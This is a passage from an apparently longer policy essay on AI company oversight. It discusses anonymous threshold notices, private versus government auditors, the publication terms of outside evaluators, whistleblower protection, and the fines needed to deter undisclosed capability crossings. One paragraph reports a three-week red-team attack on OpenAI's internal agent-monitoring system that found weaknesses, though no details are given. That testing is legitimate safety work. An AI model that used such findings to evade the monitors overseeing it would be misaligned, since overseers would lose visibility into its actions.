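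Anonymity also makes it difficult to hold the company responsible. Citizens couldn't ask the company why it was still training a stronger version, or compare its actions with its published framework. Its own employees might not know whether the notice was about their model. If a company hadn't disclosed a crossing, an employee who knew of it would see another company's anonymous warning about hacking, assume it came from their own company, and not report the failure.

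A time limit on anonymity would preserve some of the benefit. CAISI could announce the crossing immediately and name the company within a few weeks, once the weights were secure. Permanent anonymity makes more sense for lessons from failed tests and near misses, because other developers can usually learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

### Could auditors catch a false notice?

In early 2026, within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's new law. Writing in Hyperdimensional, Ball took no side, partly because he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on the law. He complained that no trusted institution could settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

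Financial accounts don't usually cause this problem, and Ball thinks AI companies could learn from how auditing works. In the United States, a private non-profit writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees the non-profit, and private firms check each company's books against the standards. Ball estimates, based on an AI system's analysis of official filings, that audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be less than $20 million a year.

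Ball proposes private organisations that would check whether AI companies keep their safety promises and report the results to the public and the government. Insurers could require these checks before covering a company, so the checks might not need a law. Ball disclosed that he owned a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He says the plan could fail if the checks become too expensive for new companies, the checkers grow too friendly with the industry, or the process becomes a formality.

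Early drafts of the California and New York laws included audits but left open who would perform them and how the auditors would stay independent. Legislators removed those provisions, and Ball thinks that was probably the right decision at the time.

Khan doubts that private auditors are the best choice. Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, and few people are qualified to audit frontier AI. Governments certify private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, which is hardly the case with five developers. She thinks government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Ball replies, in effect, that governments struggle to hire experts and buy technology. Whether government can do the checking depends partly on its funding. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. With that much, the agency could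 plausibly check a handful of short notices, though perhaps not every claim in a long risk report.

The terms of a government check also need to be public. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before releasing it, under a voluntary agreement whose details remain secret. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the partnership but declined to explain the process. The public therefore can't tell whether officials confirmed the company's finding, tested its safeguards or only received a briefing.

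### What outside evaluators can publish

METR is the most experienced outside evaluator, and its terms for publishing reports have improved. Some earlier agreements required it to submit its reports to companies for approval. For the four-company report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval.

The companies could still redact or anonymise their private information, or withdraw silently. If a company can withdraw after a bad result, readers of the final report can't tell whether it withdrew or never took part. The evaluator could fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start.

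Outside checks are also slow. According to its list of publications, METR released its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and its review of the automated research section on November 5. The second review came nearly four months after the report's July 15 cutoff date. At that pace, no evaluator could confirm a notice within 72 hours. The company would have to publish first, and the evaluator would check afterwards whether the notice was accurate and on time.

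Evaluators can check safeguards as well as capabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A company that promises "universal monitoring" in a notice could invite the same kind of test. But evaluators are also a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

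Investigating an incident can show whether a company missed or concealed an earlier threshold crossing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Those researchers could then test what the model was capable of before the incident and compare it with what the company had told the public.

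### Catching a company that says nothing

A missing notice is harder to detect than a false one, because the auditor has no statement to check and needs a complete list of models, from which the company might omit one. Large training runs leave traces in records of computing power, electricity and staff access. An auditor could use those records to identify every large model, then ask for its test results and the date someone decided what the results meant.

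Employees may know sooner than outsiders. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had made GPT-4 available in India in violation of its own review procedure, and had told nobody. He didn't think the model was dangerous, but outsiders had no way to discover the breach.

Ball would protect employees who go privately to the Justice Department or the AI institute, but not those who publish company secrets. Ball thinks the law needs a private channel and protection from lawsuits afterwards, because an employee often can't prove a claim without revealing confidential information. Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, said it mattered a lot to him that he was legally in the clear. He also favoured an anonymous hotline to the government.

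California already protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. Since no law requires a public threshold notice, an employee who reports a missing one has to argue that the model itself is catastrophically dangerous to qualify for protection. A legal duty to give notice would make qualifying much easier, because the employee would only need good reason to believe that the company had found that a model crossed a threshold and then missed the deadline for notice.

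The penalty has to be large enough to matter. Suppose a company could gain $4 million by staying silent and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine will deter it only if

0.2 × fine > $4 million

so the fine has to exceed $20 million. California's current maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if the company were certain to be caught. If each day of silence counted as a separate violation, the fine would become large enough after about three weeks.

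Kolt and Brass also suggest a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Companies would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, Kolt and Brass would add penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting and protect companies from legal liability for making a report. That protection should be narrow, so that a company is still liable if its model later hurts people.

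Regulators should not penalize a company for an honest warning that turns out to be wrong. If they did, lawyers would tell companies to wait until they were sure, and OpenAI was not sure about Astra until two days before it released the model.
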